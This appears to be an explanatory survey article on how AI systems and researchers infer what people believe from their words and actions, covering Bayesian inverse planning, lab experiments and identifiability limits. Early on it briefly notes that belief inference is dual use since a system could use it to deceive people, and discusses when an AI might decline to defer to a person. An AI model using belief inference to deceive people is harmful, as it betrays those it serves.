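# Learning what people believe from what they say and what they do

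## What a belief is and why an AI system would need to know it

Human belief inference means working out what a person thinks is true about the world from what they say and do. AI researchers care about it because a system that acts for people, or learns from their judgements, usually has to work out what they want, and a person who is mistaken about the facts can act just like a person who wants something else.

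Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, illustrate the problem with an example. Alice, a doctor, prescribes penicillin for Charlie's ear infection. Her intern, Bob, knows that Charlie has had severe allergic reactions to penicillin. If Bob assumes that Alice's beliefs are correct, he can only conclude that she wishes to harm Charlie or that Charlie is no longer allergic. If he instead makes the more sensible guess that Alice does not know about the allergy, he will probably ask her whether she has taken it into account.

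ARCHES, by Critch and Krueger, is a research agenda of 29 directions, written with the risk of human extinction in mind. Its seventh direction is belief inference. ARCHES proposes that AI systems should infer beliefs through several channels, "including both natural language and demonstrations". A channel is a kind of evidence about a belief, here either what a person says or what they do. A demonstration is a sequence of actions that the system observes, whether or not the person meant to teach anything. ARCHES also calls the direction "dual use", because a system that can infer beliefs could use that ability to absorb human knowledge or to deceive people.

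### Belief, preference and knowledge

A belief is what a person takes to be true. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, represent it as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. For example, Alice might put 99% on "Charlie can take penicillin" and 1% on "he cannot". A preference is what a person wants, and their model represents it as a utility, a numerical score for states and actions. A belief, unlike a preference, can be false. Alice's belief is wrong because Charlie cannot take penicillin, but her wish that he recover is the same whether or not the drug helps him.

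Knowledge is narrower than belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) describes knowledge as a belief that is true and especially well supported, though philosophers have long argued over the details. Alice can be completely confident that Charlie can take penicillin, but she can't know it, because it is false. A system that tracked only what people know would miss the belief that explains the prescription.

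Language models do not always distinguish belief from fact. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this by having the user state "I believe that X" and then ask "Do I believe that X?". The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. According to the press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025), which covers the journal version, the team put 13,000 questions to 24 models, and those released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief of this kind than a true one.

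The weakness has also turned up in newer models. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, ran the test on ten open-weight models with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false claims than on true ones with "believe" and 50 points lower with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false claims. In about 43% of the sampled reasoning traces, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". So the models can mostly answer the question about the belief, but often answer whether the claim is true instead. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, which may behave differently.

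Alice's mistake is about the present state of the world. People can also be wrong about how the world works, and so about what their actions will do. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people about their heating and described a "valve theory", in which the thermostat dial controls how fast heat flows into the house. Thermostats aren't engineered this way, but Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the theory. Someone who holds it and comes home to a cold house may turn the dial to 28 degrees to warm it faster, while wanting only 20. An observer who assumes that this person knows how the thermostat works will conclude that they like a very hot house.

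In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) call a belief of this second sort the person's internal model of the dynamics, as distinct from the real dynamics. They simulated users who acted on a wrong internal model, then tried to learn the users' goals. A standard method that assumed the users' internal model was correct learned the wrong goals. The same method learned accurate goals when they gave it an internal model estimated from the users' behaviour on other tasks, where the goals were known.

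### Four reasons to infer beliefs

The heating case illustrates one of the four reasons Critch and Krueger give, that a system cannot read preferences correctly without some account of beliefs. If a model of a person leaves no room for error, someone who fails because of a false belief will appear to have wanted to fail. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person on a street map reaches a vegetarian cafe by a longer route past a closed noodle shop instead of the direct route. Perhaps the person was avoiding a tempting donut store on the direct route, or perhaps they wanted noodles and did not know that the shop was closed. An observer who assumes full knowledge has to rule out the second explanation, and with it the possibility that noodles were the person's favourite. When Evans and colleagues showed this path to 40 people and asked for explanations, false beliefs and plain preferences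 ranked above temptation.

The same concern applies to the people who oversee AI systems, since their judgements depend on what they think a system has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines this case.

Critch and Krueger also give deliberation as a reason. They want AI systems that help people think through information and reach decisions they endorse on reflection. Such a system can't judge when and how to step in without some idea of what the person already believes. Bob needs no theory of Alice's mind to mention the allergy, because it is only one fact. But a system with a thousand relevant facts has to choose among them, and the sensible choice depends on a guess about which ones the person has missed.

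An AI system would also need to know what people believe to decide when to defer, meaning to leave a decision to a person even when it thinks it knows better. In Critch and Krueger's example, Dr Betty is confident that her patient Allan should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, so she must ask him and accept his answer, even though she expects him to refuse. An AI system might follow the rule "defer when the person is more likely to be right than I am", or "defer when the person will believe that I should have deferred". It needs an estimate of the person's beliefs to apply either rule, though the two give different results when the person is wrong but still wants deference, for instance to keep humans in control. Deferring every time would avoid the estimate, but Critch and Krueger warn against it because a system that runs a city's electrical grid could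 kill people if it shut the grid down at one person's request.

Finally, people who disagree about a plan may want the same things and differ about the facts. Critch and Krueger imagine a workshop organiser considering a beautiful, secluded venue. Some invitees will come only if the workshop is held there. Others would enjoy the place but falsely believe that it is hard to reach by car. A line in the invitation about the 20-minute taxi ride corrects that belief, so nobody has to compromise. An organiser who mistook the reluctance for dislike would have looked for another venue. Where talking does not settle a factual dispute, Critch and Krueger suggest that a system may have to model each side's beliefs explicitly and look for a plan that everyone can accept given their own beliefs. They support the points about deference and plans with analogies like this one, not with tests of a system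 that infers beliefs.

### How evidence becomes an estimate

A simplified version of the noodle shop example, with invented numbers, can introduce the few technical terms needed to estimate a belief from words or actions. A woman wants lunch. She can walk straight to a cafe, or take a longer road past a noodle shop that may be closed. If the shop is closed, she can continue to the cafe.

A reward is a number attached to an outcome, such as 10 for noodles, 6 for the cafe, and 5 for the cafe after a detour. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "on a weekday, take the long road nine times in ten". The woman cannot see the noodle shop from where she stands, so she has to act on a belief about it. The standard model of an agent who must do this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the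 world, what each action leads to, what the agent can observe, and the rewards. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each state, and the agent revises these probabilities with every observation. When the woman turns the corner and sees the shutters down, her probability that the shop is open drops to almost zero.

Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the shop is open. The long road is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 to her, compared with 6 for the direct road. If her tastes are the same but she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the shop is open, the long road is worth 5.5, and she does better to go straight to the cafe.

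People do not always take the better option, so models assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(α × expected reward). At α = 0 the person chooses at random, and as α grows, the probability that they choose the action with the highest expected reward approaches 1. With α = 1, the woman takes the long road 97% of the time if she is 90% sure that the shop is open, and 38% if she thinks there is a 10% chance that it is.

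Each of those two percentages is a likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if the person held a given belief. The prior is the probability that the observer gave each belief beforehand, and the posterior is the probability of each belief once the observer has taken the evidence into account. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior over beliefs ∝ likelihood of the evidence × prior

An observer who thought the two beliefs equally probable, and then saw her take the long road, should assign a probability of 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.38), or 72%, to her expecting the shop to be open. This is inverse planning, which works back from actions to the beliefs and goals that would have produced them. Critch and Krueger propose it for demonstrations, with a POMDP as the model of the person. Evans and colleagues apply the rule to beliefs and utilities together, since an observer rarely knows either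 in advance. Bob's error in the hospital was to assume that Alice's beliefs were correct, which gives her ignorance a prior probability of zero that no evidence can raise.

Speech is handled the same way, with its own likelihood. Suppose the observer asks the woman about the noodle shop and she says it is open. If she would say so 90% of the time with the first belief and 10% of the time with the second, the posterior rises from 72% to 96%, provided that her answer depends only on her belief and not also on the road she took. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) sets out this scheme for rewards. It treats demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off as noisily rational choices, each from its own set of options, and each choice updates the same estimate of what the person wants. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*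 (2025) uses the scheme for six kinds of feedback. Multiplying likelihoods works for beliefs too, but the 2020 paper's likelihood for language is not so easy to reuse, because it scores a sentence by the robot behaviour it requests, and "it's open" does not request any.

An observer who has the wrong likelihood for a channel will draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the woman is agreeable and half the time says "open" whatever she thinks. The correct figure after her answer is then 82%, but an observer who takes her at her word will put it at 96%. Similarly, an observer who sets α at 5 when the truth is 1 will put the figure at 93% after seeing her choice of road, when it should be 72%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating people's rationality is particularly harmful when learning rewards, and the arithmetic here suggests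 a similar danger when learning beliefs.

An observer can also have the right likelihood for a channel and still be unable to tell two beliefs apart. For example, a second woman thinks the noodle shop has only a 10% chance of being open, but she loves noodles and gets a reward of 50 from them. The long road is worth 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 to her, the same as it was to the woman who was 90% sure the shop was open. The two will take it equally often at any level of noise, so an observer who does not know their tastes cannot tell from their routes which of them expects the shop to be open, though asking them might help.

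## How beliefs are inferred from actions

The noodle shop calculation assumed we knew the woman's tastes and only had to infer her belief. Usually an observer knows neither, so inverse planning has to estimate a person's goal and beliefs together. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed a Bayesian form of inverse planning to explain how people understand each other's actions, and much of the later work on beliefs builds on it.

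### From actions back to beliefs

The observer starts with a set of candidate goals and a set of candidate beliefs, and gives each pair a prior probability as its starting weight. For each pair, a planner (a program that searches for an efficient way to reach a goal) computes what a person with that goal would do if the belief were true. The observer then assumes noisy rationality to convert the planner's output into a probability for every possible action. After each action, the observer multiplies each pair's weight by the probability of that action under that pair, then divides every weight by the total to get the posterior.

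Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, write the whole calculation as one formula, for a person who takes T actions:

P(g, b₀:T | a₁:T) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Π P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

The left side is the joint posterior, the probability that the person has goal g and held the beliefs b₀, b₁ and so on up to b_T, given her actions a₁ to a_T. The sum Σ runs over every possible history of the world, s₀ to s_T, because the observer may not know the true one. The product Π runs over the steps from 1 to T. The factors are:

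- P(g), the prior probability of the goal.
- P(s₀), the prior probability that the world started in state s₀, for example with a key in one box and not another.
- P(b₀ | s₀), the probability that the person started with belief b₀ if the world was in state s₀. For someone who has looked in every box, this is close to 1 for the true belief and close to 0 for the rest. For someone who is guessing, it is spread over several beliefs.
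- P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g), the probability of the action she took at step t, given her goal and what she believed just before. This is the likelihood, and it comes from the planner.
- P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ), the probability that her action changed the world in the way the history says, for example that a door opened when she used the key.
- P(bₜ | sₜ), the probability that she held belief bₜ after the step, given the new state of the world.

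Ying and colleagues use the planner to calculate the probability of an action, which they make proportional to exp(−β × cost). Here, cost is the total cost of the lowest-cost plan that starts with the action and reaches the goal in the world as the person believes it to be. β has the same role as α in the noodle shop example.

Ying and colleagues simplify the formula for their puzzles by assuming that the person always knows the full state of the world, so that bₜ and sₜ are the same. The observer is then uncertain about the person's beliefs only because the observer is uncertain about the world. This makes the calculation much easier, but it also means that the modelled person can never have a false belief. To detect false beliefs, an observer has to let b₀ differ from s₀.

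### A key in one of two boxes

Suppose a woman walks into a workshop with a near box and a far box. One of them contains a key, and the observer thinks she is equally likely to believe it is in the near box or the far box. She knows the far box also contains a hammer. The observer assigns a probability of 0.7 to her wanting the key and 0.3 to her wanting the hammer. Whichever she wants, she has a 0.9 probability of going to the box where she thinks it is and a 0.1 probability of going to the other.

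She walks to the far box. There are four combinations of goal and belief to consider:

| She wants | She believes the key is in | Prior | Chance of walking to the far box | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the key | the near box | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| the key | the far box | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| the hammer | the near box | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| the hammer | the far box | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 |

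The products add up to 0.62. The two rows in which she believes the key is in the far box contribute 0.45, so the posterior probability of that belief is 0.45 / 0.62, or 0.73. If the observer knew that she wanted the key, only the first two rows would count, and the probability would be 0.315 / 0.35, or 0.90.

The gap between 0.73 and 0.90 arises because the woman might want the hammer. If she does, she goes to the far box whatever she believes about the key, so her walk is no evidence of that belief. Even if she never went to the wrong box, an observer who did not know her goal would only reach 0.77. A walk to the near box would have been more informative, because someone who wants the hammer is unlikely to go there. The observer would then assign a probability of 0.87 to her believing that the key was in the near box.

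In the formula, P(g) gives the 0.7 and 0.3, P(s₀) and P(b₀ | s₀) together give the 0.5 for each belief, and the action probability gives the 0.9 and 0.1. The last two factors make no difference yet, because walking takes her where she meant to go and she has not acted on anything she learned there.

Suppose she opens the far box, finds the hammer but no key, leaves the hammer and walks to the near box. She now knows where the key must be. If she wants it, she will make this second walk nine times in ten, and if she wants the hammer, one time in ten. Multiplying these figures into the table raises the probability that she wants the key to 0.92, and the probability that she first believed the key was in the far box from 0.73 to 0.87. The second walk is evidence of that false belief, even though she has already given it up, because it makes the hammer a much less likely reason for the first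 walk.

### The food-truck experiments

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) tested whether people can infer what someone wants and believes from how he moves. Participants watched animations of a student leaving his office to find lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one from him. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck, goes around the building, sees the Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

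The team varied the shape of the building, the starting point, the path and the number of trucks, which gave 78 usable animations. Seventeen people from a subject pool at MIT took part, and the team excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before he set off, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Some animations stopped when he first saw the far spot. Many participants found these confusing, so the published analysis covers only the 54 that ran to the end.

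The model represented the student as a POMDP agent. He lost 1 point for each action, and a meal was worth between −20 and 100 points depending on the truck. He saw whatever was in his line of sight and revised his beliefs by Bayes' rule when something came into view. The modeled observer considered seven possible values for each truck, or 343 sets of tastes, and combined each set with a grid of possible starting beliefs.

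The model's estimates correlated with the average human rating at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. These correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11 in a version of the model where the student always knew where the trucks were, and to 0.61 and 0.39 in a version where he could have uncertain beliefs but never revised them.

A longer paper followed six years later. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, separate what the person sees from what she concludes. For a single action, their posterior is proportional to

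Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

From right to left, the observer starts with a prior over the person's first belief B₀, her desires D and the situation S. The situation determines what she sees, P. She uses P to revise her first belief to B₁, then chooses an action A based on B₁ and D. Because B₁ depends on both B₀ and P, this person can carry a mistake from one step to the next until she sees something that corrects it.

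Their first experiment gave correlations of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, over 73 scenarios. The later paper seems to have reanalysed the earlier ratings, since both papers describe the same 78 animations and the same mix of participants (six women and eleven men, with one man excluded). The correlations therefore probably should not count as a replication.

In both analyses the model matched people's judgements about desires better than their judgements about beliefs. The 2011 paper suggests that this is because actions often point straight at a goal. Reaching for a glass shows that a person wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she believes is in the glass. The 2017 paper adds that the model had more variation to capture in the belief ratings. Ratings of desire depended almost entirely on which of seven broad types of scenario people were watching, such as "checks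 the far spot and comes back". Ratings of belief also shifted with small changes in the layout, such as how far the student had to walk before he could see the far spot. The model's estimates followed the same pattern, varying about three times as much within scenario types for beliefs as for desires.

One comparison weakens the case for using a full planner to infer beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues also tested a simple rule that had no goals, beliefs or plans and only converted movement towards or away from each truck into a rating. It scored 0.77 on beliefs, almost the same as the planner's 0.78. They reply that the rule's estimates fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and that it did worse than every other model on desires, at 0.62. It also needed ten weights fitted to the participants' own answers. These are fair points, but the planner adds very little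 if the aim is only to reproduce the belief ratings in this experiment.

Their second experiment separates the two approaches more clearly. The experimenters told 176 online participants that a person prefers Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. Participants saw only the person's path, not where the three carts stood, and rated the six possible arrangements of the carts. The planner correlated with human judgements at 0.91, while the movement rule, refitted with 48 weights, correlated at 0.61. The participants judged the locations of the carts, so this is a less direct test of belief attribution, but it shows that an observer who knows someone's tastes can use her actions to learn about things that only she has seen.

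All these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The student was a triangle following a path the experimenters had designed, so he had no real beliefs against which to check the inferences. A model could agree with people perfectly and share all their mistakes. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that people may assume others are more rational than they are, and that the model could describe how people explain behaviour well in settings where it describes the behaviour itself poorly. The assumption of rationality suits walking to lunch, since most people plan short walks well. Even here, five of the 78 animations showed paths that no combination of tastes and beliefs could make sensible, because a shorter route was always better. Those paths accounted for most of the model's largest errors in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

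Ying and colleagues extended this kind of test to tasks that need longer plans. A player moves through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, so the player may first have to fetch a key of the right colour from a closed box. If the player picks up a red key and then walks straight past box 1, an observer can work out that the player wants the gem that needs a red key, that reaching it also takes a blue key, and that the player does not think box 1 contains one. In 18 such scenarios, 100 participants selected the likely goals and rated sentences such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". The model's correlation with their answers was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs.

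When the model assumed that the player always moves physically closer to the goal, the correlations were only 0.17 for goals and 0.04 for beliefs, because fetching a key often means walking away from the gem. The prior also mattered. The correlation for beliefs was 0.86 when the model started with every arrangement of keys equally likely, rather than with each sentence equally likely to be true or false. The gap between inferring goals and inferring beliefs nearly disappears in these puzzles, but the player always knows where the keys are, so participants never had to detect a false belief.

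### Beliefs about what actions do

Testing whether an inferred belief is right requires a person who holds a belief and can report it. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners’ knowledge from observed actions*, set up such a test for beliefs about how a machine works. They published a longer article on the approach in *Cognitive Science* in 2015.

One method assumes that the observer knows the learner's goal, such as winning a level of a game, but not what the learner thinks each action does. The observer lists possible models of the actions' effects, some correct and some mistaken, and uses inverse planning to compute a posterior over them from the learner's actions. The prior can give extra weight to misconceptions known to be common.

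In the laboratory test, 25 people learned to steer a spaceship with unlabelled buttons. Each button either usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. Participants alternated between trying out buttons and planning presses to take the ship to a given place, and they could record what they thought each button did in a menu beneath it. The model's best guess at what a participant believed about the buttons they used matched their stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans. When several beliefs explained a sequence of presses equally well, the model tended to spread its probability over all of them, as it should. The paper does not report how often a random guess would have matched, so it is hard to say how impressive 73% is. This is still a better kind of evidence than the food-truck correlations, because it compares the model's guesses with what participants themselves reported,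 and they had no obvious reason to misreport their beliefs.

Rafferty and colleagues also analysed data from 127 school students who had played a biology game as a microbe. Players bought mitochondria and chloroplasts (the parts of a cell that release energy and capture sunlight) to survive in a new environment. The researchers used their model to estimate from these purchases how many of each the students thought ideal, and the estimates predicted the students' scores on a later test of the subject. This evidence is more indirect, because the test measured general understanding and the students were not asked what numbers they had thought ideal.

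A written solution to an equation is also a sequence of actions. *Diagnosing Algebra Understanding via Inverse Planning* (Rafferty and Griffiths, 2014) applies the method to students' step-by-step working, without restricting how they may transform an equation. A wrong step can come from a false belief or from carelessness. *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback* (Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths) distinguishes mistaken rules, such as turning 1 + 3x into 4x, from slips in arithmetic, such as turning −3 + 5 + x into −2 + x. A student who follows a mistaken rule needs an explanation, while one who makes a slip may only need to check the arithmetic.

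Listing every candidate belief works when there are only a few buttons or rules, but not for something like the physics of a vehicle, where the possible beliefs vary continuously. Reddy and colleagues therefore search for the internal model that best explains a user's actions, which is a set of expectations under which those actions were sensible. Recording what happened after each action, as one would to learn the real dynamics, is not enough, because the user acted on what she expected to happen, and that may not have matched what did happen.

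The method relies on training tasks in which the observer already knows the reward. For example, if an observer knew that someone wanted 20 degrees and saw them turn the thermostat to 28, the observer could take this as a sign that the person believes the valve theory.

Call the user's internal model M(s′ | s, a), the probability she gives to ending up in state s′ if she takes action a in state s. For each training task with known reward R, the value she puts on an action is

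Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] over the next states s′ that M predicts

Here V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, which equals log Σ exp Q(s′, a′) over the actions available there, and γ is a discount on future rewards. The user picks each action with probability π(a | s), proportional to exp Q(s, a). Every task has its own Q, because the rewards differ, but all the tasks share the same M. The method then adjusts M and the Q functions to minimise

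Σ −log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

The first sum covers all the user's actions and is small when the Q functions make those actions likely. In the second, δ is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q, so this term penalises Q values that do not follow from M and the known reward. The constant ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the second term, the method could explain any behaviour with an arbitrary Q and would learn nothing about M.

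One training task is rarely enough to infer what a user believes her actions do. If she only ever steers towards one target, a belief that every action leads there would explain everything she does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different targets. They also try assuming that the user may be wrong about which button does what, but expects each button to have an effect that some button really has.

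They first tested the method on simulated users, whose internal models they knew. On a grid of 49 squares, one user had the four direction buttons mixed up in the same way everywhere, and another had them mixed up differently in different places. The method recovered the first mix-up much more easily than the second, and it became more accurate with more training tasks. The restriction on what users could expect helped with the first user and had mixed effects with the second. In another simulation, the user had to steer an object to a target and thought the arrow keys set its speed, when they actually set its acceleration. This user overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. The method correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

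Knowing the rewards made a large difference. A rival method that tried to learn the internal model and the rewards together did better than chance but much worse than learning the internal model first. Reddy and colleagues note that their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but in practice this usually makes the correct internal model too hard to find.

The study with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. Twelve participants played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. The known tasks were landings at nine possible sites. Without help they crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The internal model that best explained their actions had the game running more slowly than it really did.

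The help came from a program placed between the player and the game. When the player pressed a key, the program used the learned internal model to infer where she expected the craft to go next. It then carried out whichever action would come closest to producing that result under the real physics. Specifically, it minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the next state she expected and the one the action would cause. The program did not need information about where she wanted to land.

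With this help, participants succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between thrusters more often, performing 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

It is less clear whether the method found what the players believed. Reddy and colleagues could not compare the learned model with the players' actual beliefs, and their confidence in it rests on the success of the assistance. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is easier to land for anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believe about gravity. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. In addition, the help each player received came from a model fitted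 to earlier players, although the team checked that the player's own data led to the same model. The study is therefore good evidence that the estimate is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what the players believed.

### Estimating changing beliefs and rewards together

In the Lunar Lander study, the player could see the whole situation and could be wrong only about the physics. Often a person is also missing facts about the present, and guesses them from a mistaken idea of how things change. For example, someone who thinks buses run every ten minutes, when they run every twenty, will also be wrong, after five minutes at the stop, about how soon the next bus is likely to come.

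In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an agent chooses well given its own goals and beliefs, but that its model of how the world works may contain wrong numbers. From the agent's actions and what it could see, they jointly estimate the numbers in its model, how much it likes or dislikes things, and what it believes at each moment.

The method starts with a guess at the agent's figures and costs, then alternates between two steps. It first works out what the agent probably believed at each moment if the guess were right. It then adjusts the guess to make the agent's actions and changes of belief more probable. It repeats these steps until the guess stops improving. This is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when some of its variables are hidden. It can settle on a solution that is better than all nearby solutions but not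 the best overall.

Wu and colleagues tested it on a simulated animal that moves between two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and a coloured signal gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can press a button to open a box, but each press carries a penalty. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the animal assumed these probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

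After 5,000 time steps, the method's estimates of the animal's moment-to-moment beliefs correlated strongly with the true ones. Its estimates of the animal's assumptions and costs were close but not exact. The method overestimated how often the animal expected food to appear and underestimated how often it expected food to disappear. Those errors alone would have made a simulated animal press the button too much, but the method also overestimated the cost of pressing, which offset them. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal using the estimates, it chose each action about as often as the first, spent the same share of its time in each place and waited about as long between presses. They attribute the remaining error to limited data and expect more data to reduce it.

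## Why actions alone cannot settle what a person believes

More data might have reduced the errors in Wu and colleagues' estimates. In other cases no amount of data would help, because two combinations of belief and preference lead to the same actions. A belief is identifiable from a kind of evidence if unlimited evidence of that kind would single it out. Beliefs are usually not identifiable from actions unless the observer also assumes something about what the person wants and how they plan.

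### The umbrella

A woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it is an inconvenience of size c, whatever the weather. If she leaves it at home and it rains, she gets wet, which is an inconvenience of size L. She thinks the chance of rain is p, so the expected inconvenience of leaving it is pL. She carries it when pL > c, or equivalently when p > c/L.

Suppose she takes the umbrella. She may think the chance of rain is 0.3 and find the umbrella a small nuisance, with c/L = 0.2, or she may think the chance is 0.7 and find it a large nuisance, with c/L = 0.6. As with the two women and the noodle shop, noise in her choices does not help an observer tell the two cases apart. If L is the same in both, carrying the umbrella is better by 0.1L in both, so an observer could watch a thousand such mornings and still not know whether she expects rain.

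An observer who knows the stakes can learn more by varying them. Suppose a person loses $10 if it rains and she has no umbrella, and an experimenter charges her a fee to carry one. If she pays $3 but refuses to pay $4, then p, her probability of rain, is between 0.3 and 0.4. Smaller steps in the fee would narrow the range further.

This reading assumes that only the money matters to her. If she also dislikes being wet as much as she dislikes losing $5, she will pay up to 0.3 × $15 = $4.50 when p is 0.3, and the observer will wrongly put p at 0.45. The experimenter can correct this by changing the loss as well. Raising the loss from $10 to $20 raises the most she will pay from $4.50 to $7.50. She will pay $3 more to avoid risking another $10, so the observer can infer that p = 0.3 without knowing how much she dislikes being wet.

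Even this relies on several assumptions about her. Her belief must not change with the stakes, but it might if she takes a high fee as a hint that rain is coming. Each extra dollar must matter as much to her as the one before. A dollar must also be worth the same to her in wet weather as in dry. Suppose it is worth three times as much when it rains, because she then needs taxis, and she thinks the chance of rain is 0.25. Measured in dry-weather dollars, her expected loss is 0.25 × 3 × L = 0.75L, and the expected value of the fee she gives up is (0.25 × 3 + 0.75) × c = 1.5c. She will therefore pay up to half of L, as would a woman who thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and values a dollar the same in either weather, so changing the size of the fee or the loss cannot tell us which woman we are observing.

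### Manski's argument

Economists have the same problem when they study real choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that choices made with partial information may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities, so that they only have to infer preferences. Manski thinks this assumption is often very implausible and that findings based on it are hard to defend.

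One of his illustrations is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the division or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski considers proposers with two possible preferences and three possible beliefs about how the other player will respond. Some want only their own money, while others want the product of the two players' payoffs to be as large as possible, which is a strong form of fairness. For a sum of $100, their best offers are:

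| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Best offer for own money | Best offer for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of $0 to 100% for $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer $50, and these four include both preferences and all three beliefs. An observer who sees an offer of $25 can work out the proposer's type from the table, but one who sees $50, the offer people make most often, cannot rule out either preference or any of the three beliefs.

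His other example is the decision to go to college, which he had modelled in *Adolescent Econometricians* (1993). In this model, a young person enrols if the income they expect to gain from schooling, plus their taste for schooling, exceeds zero. The true gain averages a₁ + b₁z for someone of ability z, and the taste for schooling averages a₂ + b₂z. Manski compares two ways young people might form their expectations. They might expect to earn what graduates of their own ability earn or, if they cannot see older graduates' ability, what the average graduate earns.

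In the first case, a young person's reasons to enrol grow with ability at the rate b₁ + b₂. In the second, they grow only at the rate b₂, since everyone expects the same income. If taste does not depend on ability, so that b₂ = 0, able students in the second case enrol no more often than anyone else. They care about the returns to schooling as much as students in the first case do, but they are wrong about what those returns are. An economist who assumes that students know how their ability affects their earnings may conclude instead that they do not care about the returns, because those with the most to gain are no more likely to enrol.

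Experience might not correct young people's expectations either. Manski shows that the second case has a stable outcome in which graduates earn, on average, what young people expected, although the expectation is wrong for most individuals. He also points out that a student estimating the returns to schooling faces the same problem as a labour economist. Economists have worked on it for decades and still disagree about which data and methods to use, so it seems unjustified to assume that teenagers have solved it.

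Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities, so that the inference no longer relies on actions alone. The difficulty also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys that field and the branch of econometrics that models people's choices over time, and reports that in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

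### When the observer does not know how the person plans

Manski's choosers all maximise expected utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming that the person is rational. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The planner includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

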